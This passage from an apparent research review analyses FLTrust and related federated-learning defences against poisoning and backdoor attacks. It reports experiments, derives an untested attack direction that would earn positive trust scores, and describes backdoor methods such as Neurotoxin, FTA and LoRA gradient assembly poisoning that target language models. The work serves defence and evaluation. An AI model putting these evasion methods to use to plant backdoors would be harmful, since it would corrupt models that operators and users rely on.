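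On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time against both the trimmed mean and the median, so FLTrust's result is a clear improvement. The digits are a much weaker test because all three older defences kept the backdoor's success rate at 2% or below. This matters because Cao and colleagues also used the unevenly divided digits to test larger numbers of attackers and altered versions of FLTrust.

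### Larger numbers of attackers

On those digits, Cao and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from zero to 95%. The Krum attack defeated Krum when only 10% of clients were malicious, and the error rates of the trimmed mean and median exceeded 85% when 40% were. FLTrust's error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without attackers until 90% of clients were malicious, and the backdoor's success rate stayed near zero even at 95%.

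The size limit cannot explain the backdoor result. Of the 100 clients, 95 were malicious, and each of their normalised updates had the full permitted length. If their trust scores had been similar to those of honest clients, the merged update would have consisted almost entirely of malicious updates. Either the attackers' scores were close to zero in most rounds, or their updates did little to teach the model the backdoor. Cao and colleagues do not report the scores, so it is unclear which.

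FLTrust was also tested against the adaptive attack on every dataset. Its error rates were similar to those of FedAvg without attackers when up to 60% of clients were malicious on the fashion images and CIFAR-10, and up to 40% on the motion-sensor data. On the evenly divided digits, its error rate was still 4% with 60% malicious clients. Increasing the number of clients from 50 to 400, with 20% of them malicious, made little difference on the unevenly divided digits.

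### Separating size from direction

FLTrust limits the size of each update and tests its direction. Cao and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time to see what each contributes, again using the unevenly divided digits with 20% malicious clients. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Version | Error, no attack | Highest error, untargeted attacks | Error, Scaling attack | Backdoor success |
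|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard FLTrust | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| No normalisation | 5 | 8 | 94 | 8 |
| Negative cosines kept | 28 | 90 | 94 | 8 |
| Anchor update included in average | 7 | 94 | 8 | 1 |

Without normalisation, the untargeted attacks became only slightly more effective, so the protection against them came mainly from the trust scores. The Scaling attack, however, ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. Its backdoor worked on only 8% of triggered images, probably because updates multiplied by 100 damaged the model too badly for it to learn either its ordinary task or the backdoor. The evidence for the size limit in this comparison therefore comes mainly from one attack's effect on ordinary accuracy.

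The version with negative cosines removes FLTrust's direction test, but it also breaks the size limit, because positive and negative scores that nearly cancel can make the merged update much longer than $g_0$.

When the anchor update was included in the average, the adaptive attack raised the error rate to 94%, even though the size limit still applied. Limiting the size of each round's step is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy if attackers can influence the step's direction over many rounds.

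Cao and colleagues did not test the version that would be most informative about the limit itself, one that rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and then averages them with equal weights. Their results therefore do not show how well anchored normalisation, or anchored clipping, would work without trust scores.

### The attack designed against FLTrust

Because FLTrust discards the length of each update, an adaptive attacker has only its direction to choose. The malicious clients in the adaptive attack look for directions that maximise

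$$s^{\top}(g - g')$$

where $g$ is the merged update without the attack, $g'$ is the merged update with it, and $s$ records whether each entry of $g$ is positive or negative. The value is high when the attack pushes many weights against the direction in which honest training would move them. The attackers know $g_0$ and every honest update.

The malicious clients search for these directions by trial and error. Each starts with its update from the Trim attack, then makes a small random change, measures the effect on the formula and adjusts the update accordingly, repeating these steps 100 times. The digits model has more than 100,000 weights, so 100 random changes cover very few of the possible directions.

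The search often seems to have achieved little. On all six datasets, FLTrust's error rate under the adaptive attack was the same, to the nearest percentage point, as under the Trim attack from which the search started. The search helped the attacker when the anchor set was heavily biased. When 80% of the set came from one class, the error rate on the uneven digits was 16% under the Trim attack and 90% under the adaptive attack.

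An attacker with the same knowledge could calculate a damaging direction without a search. Let $a$ be the unit vector along $g_0$ and $b$ the unit vector along the direction of real progress, which the attacker can estimate by averaging the honest updates. Every malicious client then sends

$$\frac{a-b}{\|a-b\|}$$

This vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1-a\cdot b)/2}$ with $g_0$, and it pushes the model backwards along $b$ by the same fraction of its length. It gets a positive trust score because it points partly along the sampling noise in $g_0$, even though it points against the useful part of $g_0$.

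The damage depends on how closely honest updates agree with $g_0$. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of federated fine-tuning, reports an average honest trust score of 0.384 without attackers. If independent noise accounts for all the disagreement, $a \cdot b$ is $\sqrt{0.384}$, or 0.62, and each malicious update has a cosine of 0.44 with $g_0$. With 20% malicious clients, the merged update would advance along $b$ by $0.39\,\|g_0\|$, compared with $0.62\,\|g_0\|$ without an attack. With more than about 56% malicious clients, it would move backwards along $b$.

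With 90% malicious clients, FLTrust would keep making progress against this attack only if the honest cosine were at least 0.74, which seems high for batches of 32 examples from unevenly divided data. So the robustness that Cao and colleagues measured at 90% is probably due in part to a weak search for attacks, although this calculation is idealised and nobody appears to have tested the attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

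The adaptive attack is also designed to cause only general damage. Its formula gives a higher score the more weights move the wrong way, whereas someone planting a backdoor wants most of the model to keep improving as usual. The only backdoor attack Cao and colleagues tested was the Scaling attack, which is not adaptive.

### Later tests of untargeted attacks

The strongest support from other researchers comes from *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), which presents a new attack in which malicious clients never communicate with each other. Each attacker trains honestly and then pushes its result in the opposite direction, by an amount estimated from how far the shared model has moved in earlier rounds. With 20% malicious clients, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 81 percentage points under FedAvg and up to 79 under FLAME, but by at most 9 under FLTrust.

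Mouri and colleagues ran seven untargeted attacks against FLTrust, and its largest loss was 12.25 points. They describe it as the exception among the defences they tested. The losses were larger than those in the original experiments, but none was a collapse. Most of the data was divided evenly among clients, which favours a method that compares every client with a single reference.

The early results on uneven data have been harder to repeat. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, built on the official FLTrust code and divided the standard datasets as Cao and colleagues did. On the fashion images, FLTrust reached 88.1% accuracy under label flipping, close to the original 89%, though FedAvg did slightly better at 89.4%. They could not reproduce the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they suspect that the first experiments used an undisclosed starting model or extra image preprocessing.

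Their own method divides clients into groups with similar data, runs FLTrust inside each group and then merges the results. On CIFAR-10 under the Krum and Trim attacks, its accuracy was over 50% higher in relative terms than that of ordinary FLTrust. But each of the ten groups had its own anchor set of 100 examples, so the new method used ten times as much clean data, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the grouping.

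Rassou and Gonzalez also used photographs from wildlife cameras in three African landscapes, with ten clients for each. The Trim attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0%. However, the attack was a poor test of defences, because FedAvg, which has no defence, was the most accurate method both with and without attacks. Training also lasted only 200 rounds, so the drop may partly reflect slow learning.

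The least favourable results come from *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used FLTrust as a baseline for its own defence. One set of tests had 50 clients, all taking part in every round, and another had 500 clients, with 50 taking part in each round. In both, 10% of the clients were malicious. The paper also tested a norm bound, which clips long updates and then averages all updates equally. Those results give a rough idea of what a size limit does without a direction test.

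The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data (Dirichlet α = 1). LIE shifts each weight slightly away from the honest average. MinMax pushes malicious updates as far as possible from the honest average while keeping their distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. MinSum limits the total distance from the honest updates instead.

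| Attack | FedAvg, 50 clients | Norm bound, 50 | FLTrust, 50 | FedAvg, 500 clients | Norm bound, 500 | FLTrust, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 79.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 39.4 |
| Trim | 58.4 | 38.4 | 74.9 | 38.7 | 68.2 | 37.0 |
| MinMax | 65.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 19.1 |
| MinSum | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 36.9 |

With 50 clients, FLTrust largely withstood the LIE, Trim and MinMax attacks. It was far more accurate than the norm bound under Trim, which is consistent with earlier evidence that suggests most of its protection against untargeted attacks comes from the trust scores. Neither FLTrust nor the norm bound withstood MinSum, although the trimmed mean still reached 73.4% accuracy against it.

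In Wu and colleagues' tests with 500 clients, FLTrust did badly throughout, but attackers were probably not the main cause. Under label flipping it reached 34.7% accuracy, while FedAvg, which has no defence, reached 71.3%. When the malicious share rose from 5% to 15%, FLTrust's accuracy under the Trim attack increased from 32.9% to 39.2%. Training seems to have gone wrong regardless of the attack, but they report no result for FLTrust without attackers to confirm this.

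They suggest that the server's model stops being a good standard for the clients because it trains in every round while each client trains only occasionally. That explanation does not fit FLTrust as published, where the server keeps no separate model and starts each round from the same shared model as the clients. Occasional participation also cannot be the whole explanation, because FLTrust stayed within the losses described above when Mouri and colleagues tested it with 50,000 clients, of whom 500 took part in each round. A very small anchor set could be responsible. Wu and colleagues' own method needs only one image per class, and they do not give the size of the set they used for FLTrust.

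The two papers also report conflicting results for MinSum. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, it never reduced FLTrust's performance by more than 11.7 points, even with twice the share of attackers. The two teams may have implemented the attack differently. Wu and colleagues' printed formula contains two minus signs that cancel, so an attacker who followed it literally would push the model further in the honest direction instead of reversing it.

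## Measured failures against backdoors

FLTrust stopped the only backdoor that Cao and colleagues tested against it, but that attack relied on boosted updates, which normalisation shrinks. Later attacks don't need boosting. Some have succeeded against norm bounds, and several teams have measured high backdoor success rates against FLTrust.

### Three meanings of "subtle"

Researchers call a backdoor "subtle" or "stealthy" for three reasons. The malicious update may be small, so a size limit barely changes it. It may point the same way as honest updates, so it gets a similar trust score. Or the trigger may be faint, so a person looking at the input doesn't notice it.

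These properties need not go together. An update can be short and point directly away from $g_0$, so that it passes the size limit but FLTrust gives it no weight. An update that plants an easily visible trigger can also be short. The server never receives a triggered input, so the trigger's visibility matters to an anchored defence only if it changes the update that the attacker has to send.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, similarly distinguishes stealth in the input, in the features that a network computes from the input, and in the model's weights. The WaNet attack is stealthy in the input but not in the features, Adap-Blend is stealthy in the features but not in the input, and Grond is stealthy in all three. For anchored methods, stealth in the weights has to be divided again, because the size limit acts on an update's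 length and the trust score on its direction.

### Rare inputs inside a norm bound

Wang and colleagues also introduced a practical attack, the edge-case backdoor. It targets inputs that look easy to classify but seldom occur in the training or test data. In one version, the attacker wants the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The attacker adds no pattern to the photographs, so they contain no visible trigger. Such photographs are so rare that honest training or a small clean dataset offers little protection. With careful tuning, Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis.

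*RoFL* compared attacks on rare and typical targets under a norm bound. An attacker who took part in only one round failed on both, but one who took part continuously could slowly plant a backdoor on the rare inputs, even when the bound was tight. *RoFL* attributes this to the model's capacity to learn unusual examples, and concludes that a norm bound cannot prevent continuous attacks on rare targets. This agrees with the earlier calculation that small contributions can add up when honest training does not undo them.

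That bound did not come from clean data, but a limit based on clean data would probably do little better. At $c = 1$, such a limit roughly equals the length of an honest update, and a much tighter limit would slow honest clients too.

Continuous access may not be necessary either. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presents an attacker who anticipates how other users' updates will change the model. The attack worked against a tight norm bound even when the attacker had few opportunities to take part. Krum and the median could mitigate the attack because it was specific to norm bounds. This is weaker evidence for those defences than it seems, since an attacker who expected them could design a different update. The paper still describes a norm bound as necessary against extreme updates such as model replacement, but recommends adding other defences.

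### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

A backdoor usually fades after the attacker stops sending updates, because honest training overwrites it. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) slowed this down by concentrating the backdoor in weights that honest updates change little. They tested ten language and image tasks, always with norm clipping, and for each task they chose the smallest bound that did not harm honest training.

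A backdoor's lifespan here is the number of rounds after the attacker left in which its success rate stayed above 50%. The table gives the results for a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. In the first three tests, the attacker took part in 80 rounds, and the trigger was the opening of an offensive sentence.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor, rounds | Neurotoxin, rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
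| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |

Backdoors triggered by a single common word are hard to maintain, because training on honest clients' text constantly updates the weights for that word. The ordinary one-word backdoor disappeared in less than half the time the attacker had spent planting it. In the test with 100 clients per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious.

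Durable backdoors matter to an operator because they let an attacker leave well before the model's release. Random noise helped somewhat, cutting Neurotoxin's lifespan in one test from 70 rounds to 41. It also cut an ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13, so Neurotoxin still lasted about three times as long.

Zhang and colleagues did not test FLTrust, and it is unclear from FLTrust's formula whether it would stop Neurotoxin. Most of a gradient's length usually lies in a small number of weights, which Neurotoxin avoids. If those weights hold a share $q$ of the squared length of $g_0$, the malicious update's cosine with $g_0$ can be at most $\sqrt{1-q}$. At $q = 0.9$ that maximum is 0.32, well above the honest cosine of 0.1 in the earlier example. But the attacker would reach it only if the update matched the direction of $g_0$ exactly across all the remaining weights. A real Neurotoxin update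 might have a cosine near zero and so have almost no influence on the average.

### An untested claim about FLTrust

*FTA* combines a barely visible trigger with an update that resembles honest ones. A small neural network generates a separate trigger for each image, so that the model's internal features for the altered image resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. The model can then reuse what it has already learned about that class, so planting the backdoor takes a smaller change to the weights.

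One of the ten clients in each round was malicious. Under a norm bound recomputed every round, FTA had the highest overall backdoor success of the attacks tested. Its success rate exceeded 98% on a set of handwritten characters, but the bound also failed against the older attacks on that dataset, because honest updates had large norms, which made the bound loose. Under FLAME, which removes updates that differ in direction from the rest, FTA succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes.

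The trigger cannot be arbitrarily faint. On three of the four datasets, the attack's success fell almost to zero as the experimenters shrank the trigger, because the model could no longer learn the pattern. On black-and-white images, a person could still see triggers large enough to work.

An appendix states that FTA can also evade FLTrust. The paper infers this from FLAME, because both defences compare directions by cosine similarity, and does not test it. The appendix adds that FLTrust's need for clean data may be impractical.

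The inference is plausible, because if the malicious update has the same cosine with $g_0$ as the nine honest ones, FLTrust scales it to the full length of $g_0$ and gives it a tenth of the weight. That is close to what the attacker gets under norm clipping, where the backdoor succeeded. But FLAME compares clients' updates with one another, while FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's. On Tiny-ImageNet, FLAME did relatively poorly even against the older attacks, because honest updates pointed in widely different directions, so passing FLAME there is weak evidence of similarity to $g_0$. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence, since FLAME filtered out the older attacks there and still missed FTA.

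### FLTrust with four attackers in ten

Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, tested FLTrust against unscaled backdoors. They had ten clients, four of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The attackers poisoned 30% of their own images with a visible pattern, so that the model would label images of one class as another when the pattern was present, such as a digit 0 as a 5.

Each range in the table gives the attack success rate against FLTrust, as a percentage, across three target classes. On the uneven data (Dirichlet α = 0.5), each attacker trained with only part of the pattern. Without a defence, the rate was at least 91.9% in every test.

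| Dataset | Even data, whole pattern | Uneven data, divided pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.3–100 | 74.5–96.8 |
| Fashion images | 35.5–57.3 | 60.3–76.7 |
| Digits and letters (EMNIST) | 4.7–82.4 | 0.5–16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2–94.8 | 70.2–79.4 |

FLTrust gave almost no protection on the evenly divided digits and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it also reduced ordinary accuracy to 72–75%, compared with 84–86% for FedAvg. On digits and letters it worked well for some targets, but on the even data its success rate ranged from 4.7% to 82.4% depending only on which class the attacker targeted. A test with a single target could therefore have made FLTrust look either effective or ineffective.

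In a separate test with 20 clients, FLTrust was effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when 10% were malicious, although it lost substantial accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its protection declined sharply as the share of attackers increased. Most of each attacker's data was clean, so its update could resemble an honest one and earn a similar trust score. With similar scores, the four attackers in the ten-client tests would have had about 40% of the weight.

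The MNIST result contradicts that of Cao and colleagues, who measured almost no backdoor success on the same digits with 95% malicious clients. Their clients took one training step per round, while those of Ding and colleagues made a full pass over their data, which is about 24 batches when the digits are divided evenly. Ding and colleagues also used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient. An attacker's training could therefore quickly change the weights for normally blank pixels, while honest clients left them alone. That would put more of the malicious update into the backdoor, but nobody has tested whether it explains the difference in results.

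The paper's own method gives indirect evidence of where the backdoor was. After training, the server runs clean images through the model, finds the neurons that barely activate, and reverses the changes that training made to the weights connected to them. This cut attack success to at most 0.6% on the even data and 3.6% on the uneven data, with little loss of accuracy. The backdoors must therefore have depended heavily on connections that clean images barely use, as expected from the argument about untested directions. An attack like FTA, which reuses the neurons of an ordinary class, might be harder to remove this way.

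### Trigger strength in network traffic

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), a preprint on intrusion detection, provides the most direct test of when clean data helps. Its models classify network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The backdoor makes a model label malicious traffic benign whenever the attacker has added a fixed amount, called the trigger's strength, to a few of the traffic's measured features. Tusar and Sazid standardised the features, so a strength of 5 is probably five standard deviations.

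Most tests had ten clients, two of them malicious, and data divided unevenly among the clients (α = 0.3). The server held at least 1,024 clean records that no client had. Tusar and Sazid repeated each test with six random seeds. Besides FLTrust, they tested their own method, RepGuard, which scores each client's model on the clean records. A model scores well if its internal features and outputs resemble those of the server's model and it classifies the records accurately. The server keeps the highest-scoring clients, which means six out of ten when it allows for two attackers.

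The table gives the percentage attack success rate with a trigger strength of 5.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33 | about 100 | about 100 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9 | 58.6 | 57.0 |

On the first dataset, the two-point difference between FedAvg and FLTrust is much smaller than the variation between seeds. FLTrust did protect ordinary performance. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare and common classes equally, was 0.626, compared with 0.296 for FedAvg. The malicious clients also sent reversed updates, which FLTrust's direction test is well suited to excluding. An operator who looked only at ordinary performance would see a large improvement and no sign of the backdoor.

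On NF-ToN-IoT, the defences appear to have made the backdoor worse. Tusar and Sazid attribute the lower backdoor rate of undefended FedAvg to a weak classifier rather than to resistance. If reversed updates kept the undefended model from learning much, they may also have kept it from learning the backdoor.

FLTrust's advantage over FedAvg on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 is statistically significant, but part of its apparent protection may come from being a better classifier that recognises more malicious traffic. In that dataset, 96% of the traffic is benign, which is also the label the attacker wants. A model that called everything benign would have an attack success rate of 100% without any backdoor. Its balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the ten classes, would be 0.10, and its macro-F1 about 0.10. FedAvg scored 0.152 and 0.123. Tusar and Sazid do not report how often each model labelled malicious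 traffic benign without the trigger. That rate would show whether better classification explains part of the difference.

Trigger strength had a much clearer effect. When only the strength changed, a trigger of strength 0.5 succeeded 40% of the time against FedAvg, 23% against FLTrust and 10% against RepGuard. At strengths of 2 and above, the trigger succeeded almost every time against all three.

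At a strength of 1, Tusar and Sazid also varied how unevenly they divided the data and how many clients were malicious. The table again gives the attack success rate as a percentage.

| Setting | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (most uneven) | 100 | 86 | 48 |
| α = 0.3 | 92 | 99 | 64 |
| α = 1 | 98 | 98 | 58 |
| α = 10 (most even) | 98 | 98 | 94 |
| 1 of 10 malicious | 84 | 67 | 49 |
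| 2 of 10 malicious | 94 | 98 | 68 |
| 3 of 10 malicious | 99 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 of 10 malicious | 99 | 100 | 64 |

FLTrust lowered attack success only on the most uneven data and with a single attacker. RepGuard did better in every setting, but its advantage nearly disappeared on the most even data, where comparing clients with a clean reference should be easiest. The reason is not obvious. Results varied widely between seeds (31 percentage points for RepGuard at α = 0.1), and with so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance.

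Unlike FLTrust, RepGuard mixes the server's own update into the average, a step that Tusar and Sazid call root anchoring. This pulls the model towards the clean data and dilutes the clients' updates, whatever their length, but does not limit their size. When Tusar and Sazid removed the step, attack success rose from 49% to 71%, though the results varied widely.

Knowing the trigger helped more than any of these refinements. In one version of RepGuard, the server applied the attacker's exact trigger to its clean records and marked down clients whose models then changed their answers. Attack success fell from 49% to 12%. A real server would not know the trigger, so Tusar and Sazid present this only as an upper bound on what the filter could achieve. They argue that the near-zero attack success rates in earlier work on this family of defences also depended on knowing the trigger.

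Another test used an attacker who tried to evade RepGuard by keeping the model's internal features on clean data close to those of the shared model. The attack success rate under RepGuard hardly changed, at 38.7% compared with 39.8% for the standard attack. Under FLTrust it fell from 57.7% to 45.4%, and it fell slightly even under FedAvg, so the added constraint may have weakened the backdoor itself. This attacker did not try to match $g_0$ or raise its trust score, so the result is little evidence of how FLTrust would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

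The experiments used small networks on tabular data and lasted only three or five rounds. They show that a strong backdoor can take hold quickly, but not how a weak one would develop over hundreds of rounds. Tusar and Sazid also tested FLTrust as a whole and report neither update lengths nor trust scores, so the results cannot show how often the size limit shortened a malicious update, or how anchored clipping would work alone.

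### Why a strong trigger may need a smaller update

The results of the sweep over trigger strengths may seem surprising, since a strong trigger is the least subtle attack on the input. A simple model may explain them, although Tusar and Sazid did not test it.

Suppose a classifier scores "benign" by a weighted sum of the input features, and the trigger adds an amount $a$ to each of $k$ features. The attacker wants the trigger to raise the score by $s$. The smallest weight change that does this has length

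$$\|\Delta w\| = \frac{s}{a\sqrt{k}}$$

With $k = 5$ and $s = 4$, a trigger of strength 0.5 needs a change of length 3.6. The length falls to 0.9 at strength 2 and 0.36 at strength 5, so stronger triggers need smaller updates, although they make the input look more suspicious. An attacker who can move the model by at most 1 per round could plant either of the stronger triggers in one round but would need at least four rounds for the weakest.

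A strong trigger also moves the input further from ordinary traffic. After a shift of half a standard deviation, many malicious records still resemble others that honest clients have labelled correctly, so honest training works against the backdoor. There may be few genuine records five standard deviations away, in which case neither honest training nor the clean dataset does much to correct the backdoor.

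The formula covers only the effect of the weight change on the trigger itself. It leaves out any reaction the model already has to the trigger, which FTA exploits by designing each alteration around the target class. A faint but carefully designed trigger can therefore need only a small update, and so can a crude but strong one. A deep network's response is also more complicated than a weighted sum.

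Tusar and Sazid conclude that defences based on clean data make attacks harder by forcing attackers to use larger, more detectable triggers. This helps if someone inspects the inputs. On a network, an operator might notice traffic with extreme features, but the federated server would not receive that traffic during training.

### What a fair test needs

Many of these disagreements come from how researchers test defences. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Only nine papers reported any measure of the attack's stealthiness. The review covers backdoor defences in general, and its own experiments used only images and no federated training, but tests of FLTrust have the same weaknesses.

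In more than 3,000 experiments, Abad and colleagues found that a defence's performance varied greatly with the dataset, the model and the attack. Several defences that worked on digits failed on a large collection of photographs, where they either left the backdoor in place or destroyed ordinary accuracy. Even with the same dataset, model and attack, success rates varied widely over ten runs for more than half of the defences. Tusar and Sazid similarly found that the attack success rate against RepGuard on the most uneven data rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six, while an apparently large advantage on another dataset disappeared.

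A fair comparison must also withhold information that the defender wouldn't have in practice. Tusar and Sazid list errors in earlier intrusion-detection studies, including an earlier version of their own. Some studies took the trusted records from the clients' data, or used the test data when standardising the features. Others gave the filter the attacker's trigger. Published descriptions can also be too vague for others to reproduce a method. A rival defence called P4P had no public code, so Tusar and Sazid rebuilt it from its paper. Their version performed no better than FedAvg. They attributed this to settings that the paper did not fully specify, rather than to a flaw in the method, because the paper had reported gains in accuracy.

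An attack on an anchored limit can be subtle in three ways, so separate tests could vary the length of the malicious update, its cosine with $g_0$, and the trigger. *Color Matters* (2026) reports that even a trigger's colour affects its success in federated learning, so testing with one white square is not enough. The attacker should know the limit and try to plant a backdoor within it, rather than just damage accuracy. Researchers should also test the size limit without trust scores, and report the lengths and cosines of honest and malicious updates.

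Researchers should also compare the attack success rate with how often a clean model gives the attacker's chosen label. This baseline can be high on heavily imbalanced data, as the intrusion-detection results suggest. They should continue training after the attackers leave to see whether the backdoor lasts, and report how the defence affects accuracy when there is no attack.

No team can test every combination of dataset, model and attack. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time to test about 15 defences. They recommend choosing a few datasets, models and attacks that differ in kind, rather than many similar ones.

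## Language models and other pretrained models trained through adapters

Most of the experiments above trained every weight of a fairly small model. Most clients lack the computing resources to train a large pretrained model in full, so federated systems usually freeze most of the weights and have clients train a small part. That part can be the final layer, called the head, or an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the model. Clients send only their changes to that part.

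A provider that has already trained the model centrally can easily build a trusted dataset by keeping some of its clean data. But with adapters, the server measures the length of the update to the adapter's parameters, and for the most common kind of adapter, that length is a poor guide to how much the model changes.

### A final layer and 1,000 retained images

*Federated Art Chase* covers the simpler case where clients train only the head. The provider first trained an image network on ten classes of hand-drawn sketches. Ten clients with uneven data then trained the head, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 weights. The server kept 1,000 images, 100 from each class. In every round, it trained a copy of the head on these images with the same settings as the clients, including one pass over the data, the same batch size and the Adam optimiser. It then applied FLTrust's trust scores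 and normalisation.

The server matched the clients' number of passes over the data, not their number of steps. The step counts were still fairly close because the datasets were similar in size. The server took 8 steps and each client took between 8 and 14.

The malicious clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their training images, labelled those images "donut" and otherwise followed the rules. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after 50 rounds and the malicious clients' share of the total weight, both as percentages.

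| Malicious clients | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust | Weight, FedAvg | Weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3 | 4.0 | 50.1 | 26.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 100 | 100 |

FLTrust greatly weakened the backdoor when up to half the clients were malicious, with no measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. But with five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

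Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded a client. It gave the attackers less weight because their updates agreed less with the anchor update. The study argues that the size limit must have helped too, because the backdoor's success rate fell by more than the attackers' weight did. But the success rate rises steeply with weight even under FedAvg, from 0.7% at a weight of 9.8% to 21.9% at a weight of 34.3%, so the lower weight might explain much of the improvement.

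The run with ten malicious clients is more informative about the size limit, because trust scores could then only move weight from one attacker to another. The limit was almost the only protection left, and the backdoor still succeeded half the time. In a similar run, all ten clients relabelled their circles as donuts. The model reached the point of misreading 80% of circles in round 9 with FLTrust and in round 7 without it, but the final rate was 97.8% in both cases.

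In the relabelling attack, the number of malicious clients was a poor measure of the threat. Three clients who held 64% of the circles made the undefended model misclassify 12.6% of circles, and FLTrust cut that rate to 0.8%. Five clients who held only 21% of the circles had no effect, even without a defence.

These results come from single runs, and none of the attackers adapted to FLTrust. The anchor images came from the same distribution as the test images, which favours the defence. The frozen layers made the attackers' task harder, because the head could learn the trigger only from features the network already computed.

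A possible drawback of retained data is that the model has already learned from it. About 80% of the anchor images were probably in the original training set, so their gradients should be small. With ordinary gradient steps, this could make the anchor update too short. Adam largely prevents that, because in the first step of a round it moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, here 0.001. The length of that step is therefore about $0.001 \times \sqrt{12{,}810}$, or 0.11, however well the model fits the images. The drawback of Adam is that the limit may shrink little as the model improves.

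### Why the length of a LoRA update can mislead

Language models more often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable product $AB$, where $A$ is tall and thin and $B$ is short and wide. The width of $A$ is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 65,536.

Each client trains its own adapter matrices, $A$ and $B$. In a common design, the server checks and averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. The model's behaviour depends on this product, which the server never checks.

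Suppose each matrix holds a single number and the shared values are $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, so the product is 1. One client changes them to 1.2 and 0.8, and another changes both to 1.2. Both clients have moved each number by 0.2, so their updates are equally large under a limit on $A$, a limit on $B$, or a limit on both together. But the first client's product is 0.96, a change of 0.04, while the second's is 1.44, a change of 0.44, which is 11 times as large.

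In general, changes of $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ alter the product by

$$\Delta A\,B + A\,\Delta B + \Delta A\,\Delta B$$

Separate limits on $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ therefore cap the change in the product, but the cap depends on the current sizes of $A$ and $B$. If the shared values were 3 and 3, raising both by 0.2 would change the product by 1.24 instead of 0.44. An anchor update of constant length would allow larger changes to the model as the adapter grew.

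FLTrust's direction test would separate the two clients in the example if the anchor update raised both numbers. The second client would have a cosine of 1 and the first a cosine of 0. But the test compares changes in $A$ and $B$, and two updates that change these matrices differently can change their product in the same way.

If the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, it has to measure their product after merging as well as each client's own product, because the averaging combines each client's $A$ with every other client's $B$. Suppose one client sends $A = 2$ and $B = 0$, and another sends $A = 0$ and $B = 2$. Both products are 0, but the averages are $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, whose product is 1.

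It can do this without building the full matrix, because

$$\|AB\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((A^\top A)(B B^\top)\big)$$

and at rank 8 the two matrices in brackets are only 8 by 8. (The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.) To measure a change in the product, the server can place the old and new matrices side by side and use the same formula at twice the rank. An anchored method could compare this length with the change that the server's own training makes to the product. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, acknowledge that such checks are mathematically feasible, but explain that federated LoRA systems usually avoid them to keep processing simple.

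Dong and colleagues designed an attack, gradient assembly poisoning, to exploit this gap. The attacker first trains an adapter offline to behave badly. In each round, the malicious client sends an $A$ and a $B$ that each look statistically normal but move the merged adapter towards the bad one. On several language models, the attack made answers less accurate or more biased but left them fluent and about as long as before. They report that standard anomaly detectors did not catch it.

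The attack also relies on small changes adding up over many rounds. This works with ordinary updates too, so the unchecked product may not be the only reason the attack succeeds. The attacker aims to shift the meaning of the model's answers in chosen ways while preserving its overall performance. The main results measure errors and bias in the answers, not how often a trigger works, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

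### Adapter size and rank

A fixed limit is even harder to choose for adapters than for whole models. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) adapted an image model and clipped every update to a length of 1, whether clients trained all 85.9 million weights or only a rank-2 adapter with about 81,400. The same limit can be stricter for one than for the other, whereas a limit based on an anchor update would adjust to the part being trained.

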